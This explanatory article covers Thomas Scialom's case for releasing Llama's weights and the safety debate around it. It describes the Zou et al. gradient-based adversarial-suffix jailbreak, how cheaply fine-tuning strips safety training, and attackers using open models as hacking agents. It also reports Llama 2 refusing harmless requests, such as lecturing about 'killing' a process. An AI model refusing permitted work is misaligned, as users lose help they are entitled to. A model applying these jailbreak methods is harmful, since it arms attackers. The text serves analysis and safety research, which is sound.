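# Thomas Scialom's views on open-weight release of frontier language models

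## Who is Thomas Scialom, and what does it mean to release a model's weights?

Thomas Scialom is a machine-learning researcher who led Meta's work on Llama 2, a large language model the company released in July 2023. He then led the later stages of training for its successor, Llama 3. A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them and a fairly small amount of code can run the model and change it. Meta published the weights of both Llama models for download, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept the weights of their leading models private. Whether developers should publish weights is a long-running dispute in AI policy, and Scialom defended the practice in interviews between 2023 and 2025.

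### From text generation to Llama

Scialom told the podcast Latent Space in July 2024 that he was working in trading when AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, made him want to understand the technology behind it. He took a six-month course and then did a doctorate shared between Sorbonne University and the company reciTAL. He defended his thesis on 6 July 2022, according to *SCIALOM Thomas*, his entry at LIP6, the university's computer science laboratory.

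His subject was text generation with reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a program to earn a higher numerical reward. The hard part is finding a good reward. The usual automatic scores count the words that a machine's summary shares with a reference summary, and they match human opinion poorly. Scialom developed alternatives, including QuestEval, which uses a model that answers questions about a text. The best reward he knew of was human judgment. In his thesis, *Natural Language Generation with Reinforcement Learning* (2022), he granted that it worked very well but called it "obviously not a viable solution in practice", because each training run needed so much human labour. A year later he was leading a project at Meta that had paid for more than a million human annotations. Few universities could have afforded that, and the finished weights contain the results of training on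 those annotations.

Before joining Meta, Scialom played a part, minor by his own account, in BLOOM, a multilingual model that the research collaboration BigScience released in 2022. His first large project at Meta was Galactica, a model for science. He then worked on Toolformer, a model published in February 2023 that learns when to use outside tools such as a calculator or a search engine. Scialom says the idea was his and that his colleague Timo Schick led the work. He is also the last author of the Llama 2 paper. Jon Krohn, who interviewed him for the Super Data Science Podcast's *Llama 2, Toolformer and BLOOM* (2023), pointed out that by academic custom the last author is usually the person who oversaw the project. On Llama 3, Scialom led post-training, the further training a model receives after it has learned to predict text.

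He is also an active investor in generative AI companies, according to ai-PULSE's speaker biography, *Thomas Scialom*. Start-ups are among the main users of free weights, so when he argues that open models are good for business, he speaks as both an employee of the company that released them and an investor in the sector that uses them.

In a January 2025 episode of the podcast AI Stories, *Llama 2, Llama 3, Agents & AGI with Thomas Scialom*, Neil Leiser gave Scialom's title as Senior Staff Research Scientist at Meta. Scialom's most recent documented affiliation is Meta Superintelligence Labs, which brought Meta's AI teams together in June 2025 (Fortune, 2025). While there, he was a lead author of *ARE* (Andrews, Benhalloum, Bettini and colleagues, 2025), which describes a platform for testing AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with software tools. He was also the last author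 of *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), which presented a set of tests built on that platform in February 2026. He may have moved since, because an affiliation on a paper shows where someone did the work. The lab launched its first closed model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 (The Next Web, 2026).

### What a downloader can do

Most people use a closed model through an app or an API, a connection that sends their requests to the developer's machines and returns the answers. The model stays on those machines, so the developer can read and filter requests, cut off a customer, or replace the model overnight.

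Anyone who downloads a model's weights has their own copy of the model. The largest version of Llama 2 consists of 70 billion numbers, which at two bytes each come to about 140 gigabytes, small enough for a portable hard drive. A hospital could run it on its own computers without sending patient records to anyone. A researcher could study how its internal calculations change from one prompt to another, which an API that returns only text does not permit. If Meta later regretted the release, it could stop offering the file, but it could not take back the copies already made.

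People who download the model can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to change its behavior. Krohn's company fine-tuned the smaller versions of Llama 2, with 7 or 13 billion weights, on its own data for a handful of narrow tasks. He said such work typically costs tens or hundreds of dollars, thanks to a technique called low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. He also said the fine-tuned models matched or beat GPT-4 on those tasks in the company's own tests. Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning too, but they decide which data to accept and they keep the resulting model.

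Relying on an API also causes more mundane problems. When Andrews and colleagues tested agents on tasks with deadlines, closed models scored lower in real time, largely because providers limited the number of requests. The team left those results out because nobody could reproduce them, and noted the advantage of hosting an open model oneself.

People who have the right to run a model also need a machine that can run it. Krohn's 7- and 13-billion-weight versions can fit on a single graphics processor. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion weights, and Scialom told Latent Space that it would run on one node, a server holding several such processors, if users first rounded each weight to eight bits. Few households own such a server, so many users of open models rent access to them from a hosting company, and they mainly gain a choice of host over a closed API.

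### How Meta trained Llama 2

The first stage of training produced a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Llama 2's base model learned from two trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Nobody has to label this text, because the next word in any document is the right answer. Scialom told Krohn that a model's capabilities emerge at this stage but are hard to access. A base model may well follow a question with four more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

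Fine-tuning turns a pretrained model into something people can talk to. In its simplest form, annotators write good answers to a range of requests and the model learns to imitate them. Krohn said that Dolly 2.0, the open model his company had been using, had 10,000 such examples, while Llama 2's fine-tuning used more than a million data points of all kinds.

Most of that million went into reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The model produces several answers to the same request, a person picks the better one, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer people pick. Scialom said he began the project thinking of RLHF as the cheap alternative to paying people to write answers, which he would have preferred with an unlimited budget. He changed his mind because even an excellent programmer writes some bad code, and a model that imitates the programmer learns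 to write bad code too. If the model instead writes ten versions and a person rejects the poor ones, it can do better than the annotator's average and sometimes better than the annotator's best. He gave the example of a haiku about language models, which he could not write in an hour but could easily judge.

Safety training uses the same two techniques. Annotators write or choose answers that refuse a harmful request or handle it carefully, and the model learns to respond that way. This behavior is stored in the same weights as the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry. A developer can't protect it separately when releasing the weights, so anyone who can fine-tune the model can also train it to stop refusing. Meta also released Llama 2 as both a chat model and a base model, and the base model had no safety training.

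### Galactica

Meta had already had a difficult public release with Galactica, in which the difference between a base model and a fine-tuned one was central. The team behind Papers With Code, a research website that Meta had acquired, trained Galactica on scientific papers and reference works. Meta hoped it would help researchers find and connect results. On 15 November 2022, the company published the weights and opened a demonstration on the web. Users quickly got it to produce confident, well-formatted articles with false or invented content. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, was among the scientists who called it dangerous, because its errors read like authoritative science. Meta withdrew the demonstration after three days, but the weights stayed online, so the model was still available.

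Scialom gave Krohn his account ten months later. He said that Galactica was only a base model, that the team had presented it far too much as something that could answer questions, and that the claim on its web page that it could write a paper was a little overstated. He also thought the timing was unlucky, because many critics of language models were vocal on Twitter and ChatGPT was still two weeks away.

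That explains why people expected too much of the demonstration, but it explains the invented content less well, because fine-tuning does not stop models from making things up. ChatGPT had been through RLHF and still became notorious for citing papers that did not exist, as Krohn observed in the same conversation. Scialom answered this sort of criticism by saying that Galactica was good at citations. He said that if asked for the paper on "Chinchilla", a nickname for a well-known result about how much data a model needs, it would find the right one even though the title gave little help. He also said, without giving figures, that it beat some scholarly search tools in the team's tests.

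Scialom told Latent Space that he had worked on a fine-tuned version of Galactica, called Galactica Instruct, which could insert references into a manuscript on Overleaf, an online editor for scientific writing. Meta never launched it because of the backlash, but it was the company's first project to collect human annotations for RLHF. When ChatGPT appeared and Meta's leadership wanted an answer to it, Scialom's team used that experience on Llama 2.

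### Open weights and open source

Scialom and Meta call Llama 2 "open source", but "open-weight" is more exact. In software, open source means that anyone may read, use, change and share a program's source code for any purpose. The nearest equivalent for a language model would include the training data and the training code, since both are used to produce the weights.

The Llama 2 paper describes the training data as a new mix from publicly available sources, without listing them. It explains the training methods at some length, which Scialom counted among the project's main contributions. But Meta did not publish the data, the full training code or the million or so annotations it had bought, so outsiders can alter Llama 2 freely but cannot rebuild it or check what went into it. Meta also held back a fourth version of the model, with 34 billion weights, after a poor result in safety tests.

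The licence also limits how people can use a model. The first Llama, released in February 2023, was for research only, so Krohn's company could not use it in a product. Llama 2's licence allowed people to use the model commercially for free, modify it and redistribute it. But any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly active users in the month before the release had to ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta could refuse. Start-ups that passed 700 million later were exempt, so in practice the clause affected only a handful of companies, including some of Meta's largest rivals. The licence also prohibited a list of uses and barred developers from using Llama 2's output to improve other language models. Meta relaxed that last restriction with Llama 3.1 in July 2024.

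The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the most widely used definition of open-source software, said in July 2023 that these terms do not meet it, because an open-source licence may not exclude particular users or fields of activity. For arguments about safety, whether the licence counts as open source matters less than how it restrains users. It gives Meta grounds to sue someone who breaks the terms, but no technical means of stopping them and no way of finding out what someone does with the model on a private machine.

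### The record of his views

Scialom has not published an essay on openness. His views come from four interviews: Super Data Science in September 2023, Latent Space and DataFramed in July 2024, and AI Stories, a 52-minute episode whose chapter on why open source matters lasts about two minutes. The papers he co-wrote present the positions of large teams, so they are weaker evidence of what he personally thinks. The interviews were also friendly. Krohn, the Super Data Science host, told Scialom he was delighted to be using Llama 2 and did not press him hard on the risks.

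The interview transcripts contain errors and need to be read with care. The Latent Space transcript has "LlamaTree" for Llama 3 and "backslash" for the backlash against Galactica. These errors are easy to correct, but others affect the meaning. In the Super Data Science interview, Krohn asked whether artificial general intelligence, a system able to learn whatever a human can, should be open as well. In the transcript, Scialom favours openness, warns against rushing, and ends with "it doesn't mean we need to make it a responsibility", but he probably said that openness is no excuse for irresponsibility.

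## Why did Scialom favour releasing the weights?

Scialom's reasons for publishing weights were mostly practical. He talked about what researchers and programmers could do with their own copy of a model, and said little about who ought to control the technology until Krohn raised artificial general intelligence. Meta's wider case also included the claim, made in the Llama 2 paper and by his colleagues, that outsiders who can examine a model will help make it safer.

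### Access for researchers

On the Super Data Science Podcast in September 2023, Scialom said that keeping the strongest language models behind an API had hurt research, kept academics from exploring them and hindered commercial uses. He said the field would be "nowhere without open sourcing" and cited BERT, the transformer and GPT-1.

BERT is a good example because, after Google published its weights in 2018, researchers adapted it to tasks such as sorting documents and finding answers in a text, often with a few hours of fine-tuning on one machine. Scialom had started his doctorate two weeks before BERT appeared, so he saw the effect as a student. The other examples support his case less. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, spread because Google researchers described it in a 2017 paper, which others could follow without anyone's trained weights. GPT-1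 had about 117 million weights, some 600 times fewer than the largest Llama 2, and could do little good or harm. This history shows that the field gained a great deal from papers and small open models, but it doesn't settle whether the field also needs the weights of the strongest models.

In July 2024 he told Latent Space about a related difficulty. When his team began work on Llama 2, nobody had published how to do RLHF at scale. The team did not know whether to buy 100,000 human annotations or ten million, which algorithm to use, or how often to retrain the model, and so had to "reinvent the wheel". But this is a complaint about secret methods rather than withheld weights. If OpenAI had published ChatGPT's weights, Scialom's team would still not have known how many annotations went into them, whereas a good paper would have told them. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) makes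 the same complaint about closed developers, saying that their fine-tuning is often hard to reproduce and that this limits research on alignment, the problem of getting models to do what people intend.

Researchers can also learn a fair amount through an API, as Scialom knew from experience. Before Llama 2, he worked on Unnatural Instructions, a project that used one of OpenAI's models to invent tasks and then answer them, which produced more varied training examples than the academic collections of the time. He called this approach a temporary solution for people who had no such model of their own. Other researchers train their own models, so they don't need a company's weights. Scialom told Krohn about a study in which researchers trained a small model on moves from the board game Othello and found that it had learned something about the game itself, beyond the sequence of moves.

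Some research requires the weights of a capable model. Researchers at Berkeley fine-tuned the first Llama on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, producing a chatbot called Vicuna. In July 2023 Andy Zou of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues used Vicuna to search for text that would make a model comply with harmful requests. They added a meaningless string to the end of a request, calculated which replacements in the string would most raise the probability of an answer beginning "Sure, here is", made a replacement, and repeated this many times. The calculation uses gradients, which measure how the output would shift with small changes to the input, and nobody can compute them from an API that returns only text. The team then tried the finished strings on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude, whose weights they had never seen. Many of the strings worked on these models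 too, though they worked least often on Claude.

For this study, Zou's team needed a set of weights on their own machines, which a developer could have provided by licensing them to approved researchers instead of releasing them publicly. Meta had tried such a scheme with the first Llama, which it offered to vetted academics, government researchers and others, according to the Linux Foundation's *Are Open AI Models Safe?*. The scheme failed because somebody leaked the weights about a week later, and The Decoder called the model "half-published, half-leaked".

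A stricter arrangement would keep the weights on the developer's machines and let approved researchers run experiments there, including ones that use gradients. This would give academics much of what Scialom wanted for them, with a lower risk of leaks. Its main drawback is that the developer would choose the researchers and might reject those most likely to embarrass it. It also wouldn't help Krohn's company, which wanted to put a model into a product.

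### Improvement by outsiders

Scialom thought openness brought more innovation in shorter cycles. Llama 2 handled only text, and only about 4,000 tokens at a time (its context length). He told Krohn that Meta had not pushed further on either point because outsiders could easily deal with both. Within a week of the release, he said, people had extended the context length and connected images to the model.

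The dates roughly support his claim. Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, and within ten days other developers had adapted it in two ways that require the weights. On 19 July LLaVA, a project by researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Microsoft, added support for it. In LLaVA a separate program turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a small trained layer converts these into the form Llama uses for words. On 28 July the company Together AI published a version of the smallest Llama 2 with a context of 32,000 tokens. Llama tracks each token's position in a text and had been trained only on positions up to about 4,000. Together divided every position by eight so that longer texts fit within that range, then trained the model further to adjust it to the closer spacing.

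They came so quickly because much of the work was already done. LLaVA had been running on Vicuna since April, and programmers had spent the spring extending the context window of the first Llama. This still supports openness, since each release gave people tools for the next, but it doesn't show that a new ability can be added to a model from scratch in a week.

Outsiders also relied on closed models more than Scialom's account to Krohn suggests. He told Latent Space that in the months after Llama 2, a lot of open models overtook it at reasoning, mathematics and code, mainly by distilling GPT-4, or training on its answers. Vicuna was likewise trained on ChatGPT's answers. The open models were therefore partly a cheap way to copy skills that a closed developer had paid for. Scialom also said that after Meta released the first Llama 3 models in the spring of 2024, nobody improved on Meta's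 own fine-tuned versions in most areas. He was understandably proud of this, but it weakens the argument. Llama 3 left outsiders fewer gaps to fill than Llama 2, for which Meta had collected no code or reasoning annotations.

Scialom also hoped that outsiders would find a way to run the 405-billion-weight Llama 3 at home. Alessio, one of the Latent Space hosts, doubted that anyone could, and Scialom agreed that this was probably true for the moment. But he said people had called the earlier Llamas too big as well, and two weeks later one was running on a Raspberry Pi, a computer about the size of a bank card.

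The precedent was weaker than it sounds, because the model on the Raspberry Pi was the smallest Llama, with 7 billion weights. Rounding each weight to four bits shrinks that model to about 3.5 gigabytes, which fits in the machine's memory, although it ran extremely slowly. The same rounding leaves the 405-billion-weight model at just over 200 gigabytes. Scialom also mentioned research on models whose weights can only be minus one, zero or one. Each such weight needs about 1.58 bits, so the larger model would still fill 80 gigabytes, several times the memory of an ordinary laptop.

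Enthusiasts partly succeeded. Within days of the release, the start-up exo labs ran a four-bit version across two high-end MacBooks with 128 gigabytes of memory each. Most people got something comparable from Meta itself, which in December 2024 released Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-weight model that it said performed about as well as the 405-billion one. At four bits it takes 35 gigabytes, which a well-equipped laptop can hold. Meta made the smaller model possible through better training, and outsiders mostly supplied the software to run it on small machines.

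Touvron and colleagues added that release saves others from repeating the work. Training the Llama 2 base models took 3.3 million hours of processor time and, by their estimate, caused emissions equivalent to 539 tonnes of carbon dioxide. But release saves work only for organisations that would otherwise have trained a comparable model, and there can't have been many. Krohn's company, for example, had been using an existing model, Dolly 2.0. Almost a third of the hours went into the 34-billion-weight version, which Meta held back.

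Meta also gains from this activity. Fortune (2024) reported that in December 2024 Manohar Paluri of Meta named distribution as one of four ingredients of a successful model, along with talent, computing power and data. He said that Llama's accessibility had been key to its success.

### Concentration of power

Krohn guessed in 2023 that Scialom would want an artificial general intelligence (AGI) to be open as well. Scialom said he opposed having a very capable model "controlled by few people". He added that nobody should rush to publish such a big technology, that other laboratories deserved credit for thinking ahead about the dangers, and that regulation would eventually come. He said an open AGI would be better than a closed one because openness had always been better and always would be.

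Nobody has built an AGI of either kind, so the evidence has to come from the history of other technologies. Cryptography fits his claim well. Designers publish their ciphers and invite others to break them, and users trust the ones that survive. Linux, an operating system that anyone may read and change, runs a large share of the world's servers. Smallpox is a counterexample. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, hold the only known stocks of the virus, and hardly anyone thinks that more laboratories should. "Always" is therefore too strong, and the answer depends on which technology AGI is compared to. Publishing a cipher helps defenders because they can replace a weak one before relying on it, whereas publishing a means of attack helps only if the defence is quick and cheap. Scialom did not say which of these he expected AGI to resemble.

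Open technology also seems unlikely to keep power from concentrating. Anyone may use Linux and the internet's basic protocols for free, and a handful of companies, including Meta, have built dominant businesses on them. Something similar could happen with models. Touvron and colleagues acknowledged that computing costs have limited the development of large models to a few players. Downloading Llama does not give anyone the means to train its successor. Downloaders can still use and alter what they have, which matters a lot if a supplier raises prices or cuts them off. But Meta decides whether to release another model, and its first from Meta Superintelligence Labs was closed.

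Scialom described Meta's aims in competitive terms. When Latent Space asked why the new Llama was so large, he said the company wanted to have the best model and be number one. He later said that Meta was working towards AGI and did not want to be late, as it had been in the past. A company can want to win and still spread power by publishing its models, but it has less reason to publish once it is ahead, which is when his worry about control by a few people would matter most.

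Wider access also helps people Scialom presumably did not have in mind. In 2024, reports emerged that Chinese researchers had used Llama to build a model for military purposes. When Fortune asked Paluri about safety, he talked about the benefits of open source instead.

His remarks on timing raise a harder problem. If rules should be in place before an AGI is released openly, whoever builds one must keep it closed until then, leaving it under the control of a few people. Publishing early avoids this, but regulators cannot later recall the copies. Scialom accepted that control by a few and rushing were both dangerous, but in 2023 he gave no test for when a model had become too capable to publish straight away. He did not have to choose between these risks because he thought current models were not yet dangerous enough to withhold.

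### Safety through outside scrutiny

Scialom told Krohn that open release carried bigger risks, so the developer had to take more care. He did not argue in that conversation, or in the one with Latent Space, that publishing a model makes it safer. Touvron and colleagues went further, writing that open release would be a net benefit to society "when done safely" and that collaboration would make the models "better and safer".

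The team had good reason to want outside help. They had tested the model only in English and warned that problems might remain in other languages. They also found that the chat model could call several software tools in sequence, although they had never trained it to use tools. With a calculator, it scored 67.1 on a set of mathematical word problems, compared with 40.4 for Toolformer, which had been trained to use tools. The team noted that tool use could raise safety concerns and asked outsiders for more research and red teaming.

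Vincent Gonguet of Meta made the argument at more length in an interview with Orange, the French telecoms company, in December 2023 or later. He said users around the world could help make Llama safer in areas such as cyber security, data privacy and content safety, and that openness shortened the time between finding a problem and hearing about it. One of his examples was Orange, which was using Llama 2 in customer service and software development and, because it also operates in Africa, could tell Meta about uses outside the Western world.

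The idea comes from open-source software, where many people examine a program, someone reports a flaw, the maintainers fix it, and everybody installs the new version.

The first half of this carries over fairly well to language models. A company's own testers have limited time and know a limited number of languages, and some flaws are found only when people with other skills look for them. New America's *Responsible Use* makes this point about outside security experts, and quotes an open letter that rejects the idea that tight proprietary control is the only path to safety. Zou's team found their attack with open weights and warned the makers of the closed models before publishing it, so the scrutiny benefited people who had never used Llama. Still, outsiders can also test a closed model by sending it requests, and Orange could have reported its experience to the owner of an API just as easily.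 Most users also don't look for dangers. According to Scialom, the two main complaints after Llama 2 came out were that it was bad at code and that it was too safe. For instance, someone who asked how to "kill" a computer process might get a lecture about killing.

Repairs are much harder. A programmer can often fix a flaw in software by changing a few lines, but no one can open a file of 70 billion numbers and correct the ones that make a model give dangerous advice in Swahili. The developer has to train the model further and publish another file. Touvron and colleagues promised to keep fine-tuning Llama 2 and release updated versions. When the owner of a closed model makes such a repair, every customer has it as soon as the new model goes live, but a new version of Llama does not change the copies that people have already downloaded, or models such as Vicuna that others have built from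 them.

Old copies of ordinary software also cause problems, but the person running an unpatched program is usually the one an attacker would hurt, so they have a reason to update. Orange would want a safer Llama for the same reason. Someone who wants a model's help with fraud, however, would prefer the flawed version, and could learn from a public report of the flaw which version to keep.

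## How did he answer the concern that users can remove safety training?

Scialom brought up the problem himself on the Super Data Science Podcast, when Krohn asked why Meta put so much work into the responsible use of Llama 2. He said that a model behind an API is easy to control, whereas publishing the weights lets anyone fine-tune it to do whatever they like. He called this a very hard challenge.

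Scialom answered that language models were "not yet at a stage" where they were too dangerous to publish, and that a developer who published one had to be more careful than a closed developer because the risks were bigger. He wanted to set a higher safety bar than OpenAI and Anthropic had, and he called their safety work invaluable. He said that Meta had applied all the methods it could, including some new ones. He admitted that the result was not perfect, since some prompts could still get past the model's refusals, and he did not claim that Meta had found a way to stop users from removing the safety training.

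He responded similarly to complaints that Llama 2 refused harmless requests. Because the release was unprecedented, he preferred to start with too much safety and relax it later if necessary, so he counted the complaints as a success. Meta had good reason to start strict, since it could not add restrictions to copies it had already released, but users could loosen those copies without waiting for Meta. Scialom said that the model was better without the system prompt Meta had added.

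Scialom was more worried about models that use tools. Krohn pointed out that systems like Toolformer connect a model to the outside world, and Scialom agreed that this raised the risks to another order of magnitude. He said a model that can take actions is different from one confined to a chat window. Llama 2 could already use tools without being trained to, so anyone who downloaded it only had to connect them.

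### What Meta did before the release

Touvron and colleagues reported that annotators began the safety training by writing requests meant to draw out bad answers about crime, hateful or self-destructive behaviour, and matters that need a professional, such as medical advice. They disguised some requests with misspellings, false premises or role play. For each request, they also wrote the answer the model should give. After a few thousand examples, the team switched to RLHF because the model's safe answers were often more detailed than the average annotator's.

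For RLHF the team trained reward models, which learn from people's choices to score answers automatically. Instructions for making a bomb may be very helpful but unsafe, so the team trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. The safety score took priority if it fell below 0.15 or if the request was of a risky kind. At that threshold, 89% of the answers the safety model flagged were unsafe, but it flagged only 55% of all unsafe answers.

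The team also tested how much safety data the model needed, using up to about 100,000 examples. More examples raised its safety score without lowering its helpfulness score, but led to more false refusals. The model wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary requests, and a much larger share of 210 harmless requests that the team had designed to look dangerous, such as one for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet.

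More than 350 people then took part in red teaming, trying to make the model misbehave to find its weaknesses. They included Meta employees, contractors and specialists in fields such as cyber security and election fraud. They found, for instance, that some early versions would call a topic inappropriate and then explain it anyway. Red teaming continued in several rounds over months, and the team used the results to train the next version. For the smallest model, the number of successful attacks per person per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45. On average, each new version resisted 90% of the prompts that had worked on the previous one.

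Finally, raters judged several models' answers to about 2,000 hostile prompts, with three people rating each answer. Touvron and colleagues reported that Llama 2's chat models had violation rates similar to or lower than those of ChatGPT and Falcon, an open model from Abu Dhabi, while Vicuna and another open model, MPT, had higher rates. Falcon's rate was low partly because its answers were short and less helpful. The team warned that its content standards probably favoured Llama 2.

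These results are good evidence that Meta brought an open model up to the level of a leading closed one, but weaker evidence that it met a higher standard. OpenAI could also filter ChatGPT's answers and repair the model after launch, so an open model with the same violation rate has less protection overall.

### The model Meta held back

Meta did withhold one model that tested badly on safety. Krohn had noticed that, on a safety chart, the 34-billion-weight chat model looked more like existing open models than like the other sizes of Llama 2. Scialom confirmed that this was one of the main reasons for not releasing it. He did not know the cause, which might have been an error in the evaluation or poor fine-tuning. The team did not want to spend up to three more weeks on it, so it decided to publish the smaller models and the most capable one without waiting.

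Touvron and colleagues gave a different reason in a footnote, saying they were delaying the model because they lacked time to red-team it sufficiently. The two accounts are compatible, since more red teaming might have explained the bad result. But someone who read only the footnote would think the tests were unfinished, whereas Scialom described a test that had gone badly. The team noted elsewhere that the model's violation rate looked similar to Falcon's. The delayed model's other results were good, as it was the most truthful of the four chat models on a standard benchmark and produced toxic text in only 0.02% of cases on another.

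The episode shows that Meta was willing to withhold a model but could not explain its own safety results. If the evaluation contained an error, the same error could have affected the three models that Meta released. Meta also withheld the 34-billion-weight base model, although it produced toxic text slightly less often than the largest base model, which Meta published. Five weeks later Meta released Code Llama, a family of programming models, the largest of which it had trained from that same base.

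### What safety training can't do

All this work took place before the release, but users fine-tune the model afterwards. Scialom reasoned that developers should train an open model more carefully because users can alter it, but careful training does little to stop them. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues noted in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that studies have repeatedly found that removing safety training takes few resources. Most people who want an altered model don't have to make one. According to Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, the model-sharing website Hugging Face already offers thousands of versions of open models whose safeguards somebody has deliberately removed.

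Llama 2 users had an even easier way to avoid safety training, because Meta also published the base models. On a benchmark of hateful language, the largest base model produced toxic text 24.6% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the chat version. Touvron and colleagues chose not to filter toxic material out of the training data, partly so that developers could use the model to detect hate speech. They told developers to do significant safety tuning before deploying a base model, but fraudsters don't have the good reasons to follow that advice that a company building a product has.

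Safety training still helps the many people who use the chat model unmodified. It makes a customer-service program less likely to insult someone or give reckless medical advice, and it may deter a casual troublemaker. A higher bar increases these benefits, but they do not address the person Scialom had just described, who downloads the weights in order to control the model. For that person, Scialom's case depends almost entirely on the claim that the model is not very dangerous even without its safety training.

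That claim was reasonable for Llama 2. On a standard set of programming problems, the largest base model solved 29.9%, while GPT-4 solved 67%. Users complained that Llama 2 was bad at code, which also made it a poor assistant for a hacker. The team had tested whether its models could help someone produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and called what it found marginal. It also said it had mitigated these problems, but users could undo the mitigations.

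### Open models in cyberattacks

Scialom's "not yet" was a judgment about the models of 2023, and open models have since become useful to criminals. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a post about attacks that use AI agents. The NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers were using software, originally designed for red teaming, that lets a model operate hacking tools. They combined it with cheap, capable open models or with closed models they accessed through illegal resellers. Attackers reportedly used one such program, Artex, in a breach at the European Commission.

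Scialom warned about this danger from tools, but the NCSC found that the agents exploited familiar weaknesses and that their tools gave them no ability a typical attacker would otherwise lack. The agents worked faster, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run, but they were noisy and therefore easy to detect. The NCSC said that ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

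Scialom never said how much harm would be too much, so somebody who shared his view in 2023 could still hold it after reading the NCSC's post. Open models had made existing kinds of crime easier to commit without giving criminals new powers, and closed models had contributed too. But plenty of organisations neglect ordinary security practice, and an attack on a hospital can harm patients even if the hospital could have prevented it. A closed developer that discovers a reseller can also cancel its accounts, while Meta and other open developers have no accounts to cancel.

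The NCSC then issued a more serious warning on 1 December in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute had built. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, nobody had planted a flaw in the test for the models to find. The NCSC's warning concerned frontier models, the most advanced ones. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues estimated that open models were six to twelve months behind closed ones. If that gap still holds, anyone may be able to download a model with similar hacking skills by the end of 2027.

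### Leaving dangerous material out of training

If users can remove a model's refusals, a developer can try to limit the dangerous knowledge the model has. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the AI Security Institute and Oxford University, tested this by training models from scratch on text without material related to biological weapons.

They began by compiling a list of suspicious terms with the help of Llama 3.3. The stricter version of their filter discarded every document containing at least two of these terms, or about 8% of the main training text. In the other version, a small classifier examined the flagged documents from the last stage of training and put the harmless ones back. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The team then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each, some on filtered text and one on unfiltered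 text.

The filtered models did no better than chance on one type of question about the forbidden subject, and they performed as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge. The team then trained them for 10,000 more steps on about 300 million tokens of text about that subject, but they still knew much less about it than the unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had failed within a few hundred steps.

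O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged limits to their work. Ten thousand training steps is not very many, and someone who can run a hundred can probably run more. They thought good training material would be harder to obtain, since the research collection they used, together with its test questions, had cost more than $200,000 to make. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. A further safeguard helped with this, but none of the team's defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied documents. The models were small, and the tests covered harmless knowledge related to weapons, not the ability to make one.

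Filtering also seems to work better for specialised facts than for behaviour. When other researchers filtered toxic text out of training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke. This partly supports Meta's decision to leave hateful language in Llama 2's data, but it is not a reason to leave in detailed virology. Hacking would probably be harder to filter out, because it relies on many of the same skills as ordinary programming.

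### Testing the altered model

A developer can also test how dangerous a model becomes when somebody deliberately alters it. Meta's red teamers had mostly attacked Llama 2 in the form Meta intended to publish. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI instead trained its open-weight model gpt-oss to misbehave before releasing it in August 2025.

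They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without making it less capable. They then trained two versions to be as good as possible at one subject each: biology, with access to a web browser, and hacking.

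They compared the results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged that o3 was below its "High" risk level, at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. In tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it was about level with o3 and three to five points ahead of the Chinese open model DeepSeek R1 with a browser. The extra training hardly improved its hacking ability. The team estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level problem to solve three quarters of them. That many attempts might be practical on an attacker's own computer but would be conspicuous against a live system.

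OpenAI released the model partly because of these results. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they had not given the rival open models the same extra training, so they probably underestimated what those models could do. They also acknowledged that they may not have found the best way to train their own model. The comparison with o4-mini, another closed OpenAI model, showed that partial filtering achieves little. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biology material in gpt-oss's training data, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, whose data OpenAI had not reduced in this way.

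Petropoulos and colleagues objected that OpenAI made the decision under its own rules and without outside oversight. They added that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable tests. SecureBio's involvement only partly answers the first objection, because SecureBio helped with the measurements but OpenAI decided what they meant.

Even so, this kind of test suits Scialom's argument much better than Llama 2's red teaming did. He defended publication by arguing that models were not yet too dangerous, and that claim has to hold for the model an attacker could make from the published weights. A developer has to repeat the test for each new model, and the results can go out of date quickly. In August 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could solve any of OpenAI's simulated networks without hints, but by December 2026 two models had solved the AI Security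 Institute's hardest test. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach the "High" level if progress continued, and said developers would then probably need new methods to keep releasing weights safely.

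## How does his position compare with others in the debate over open and closed models?

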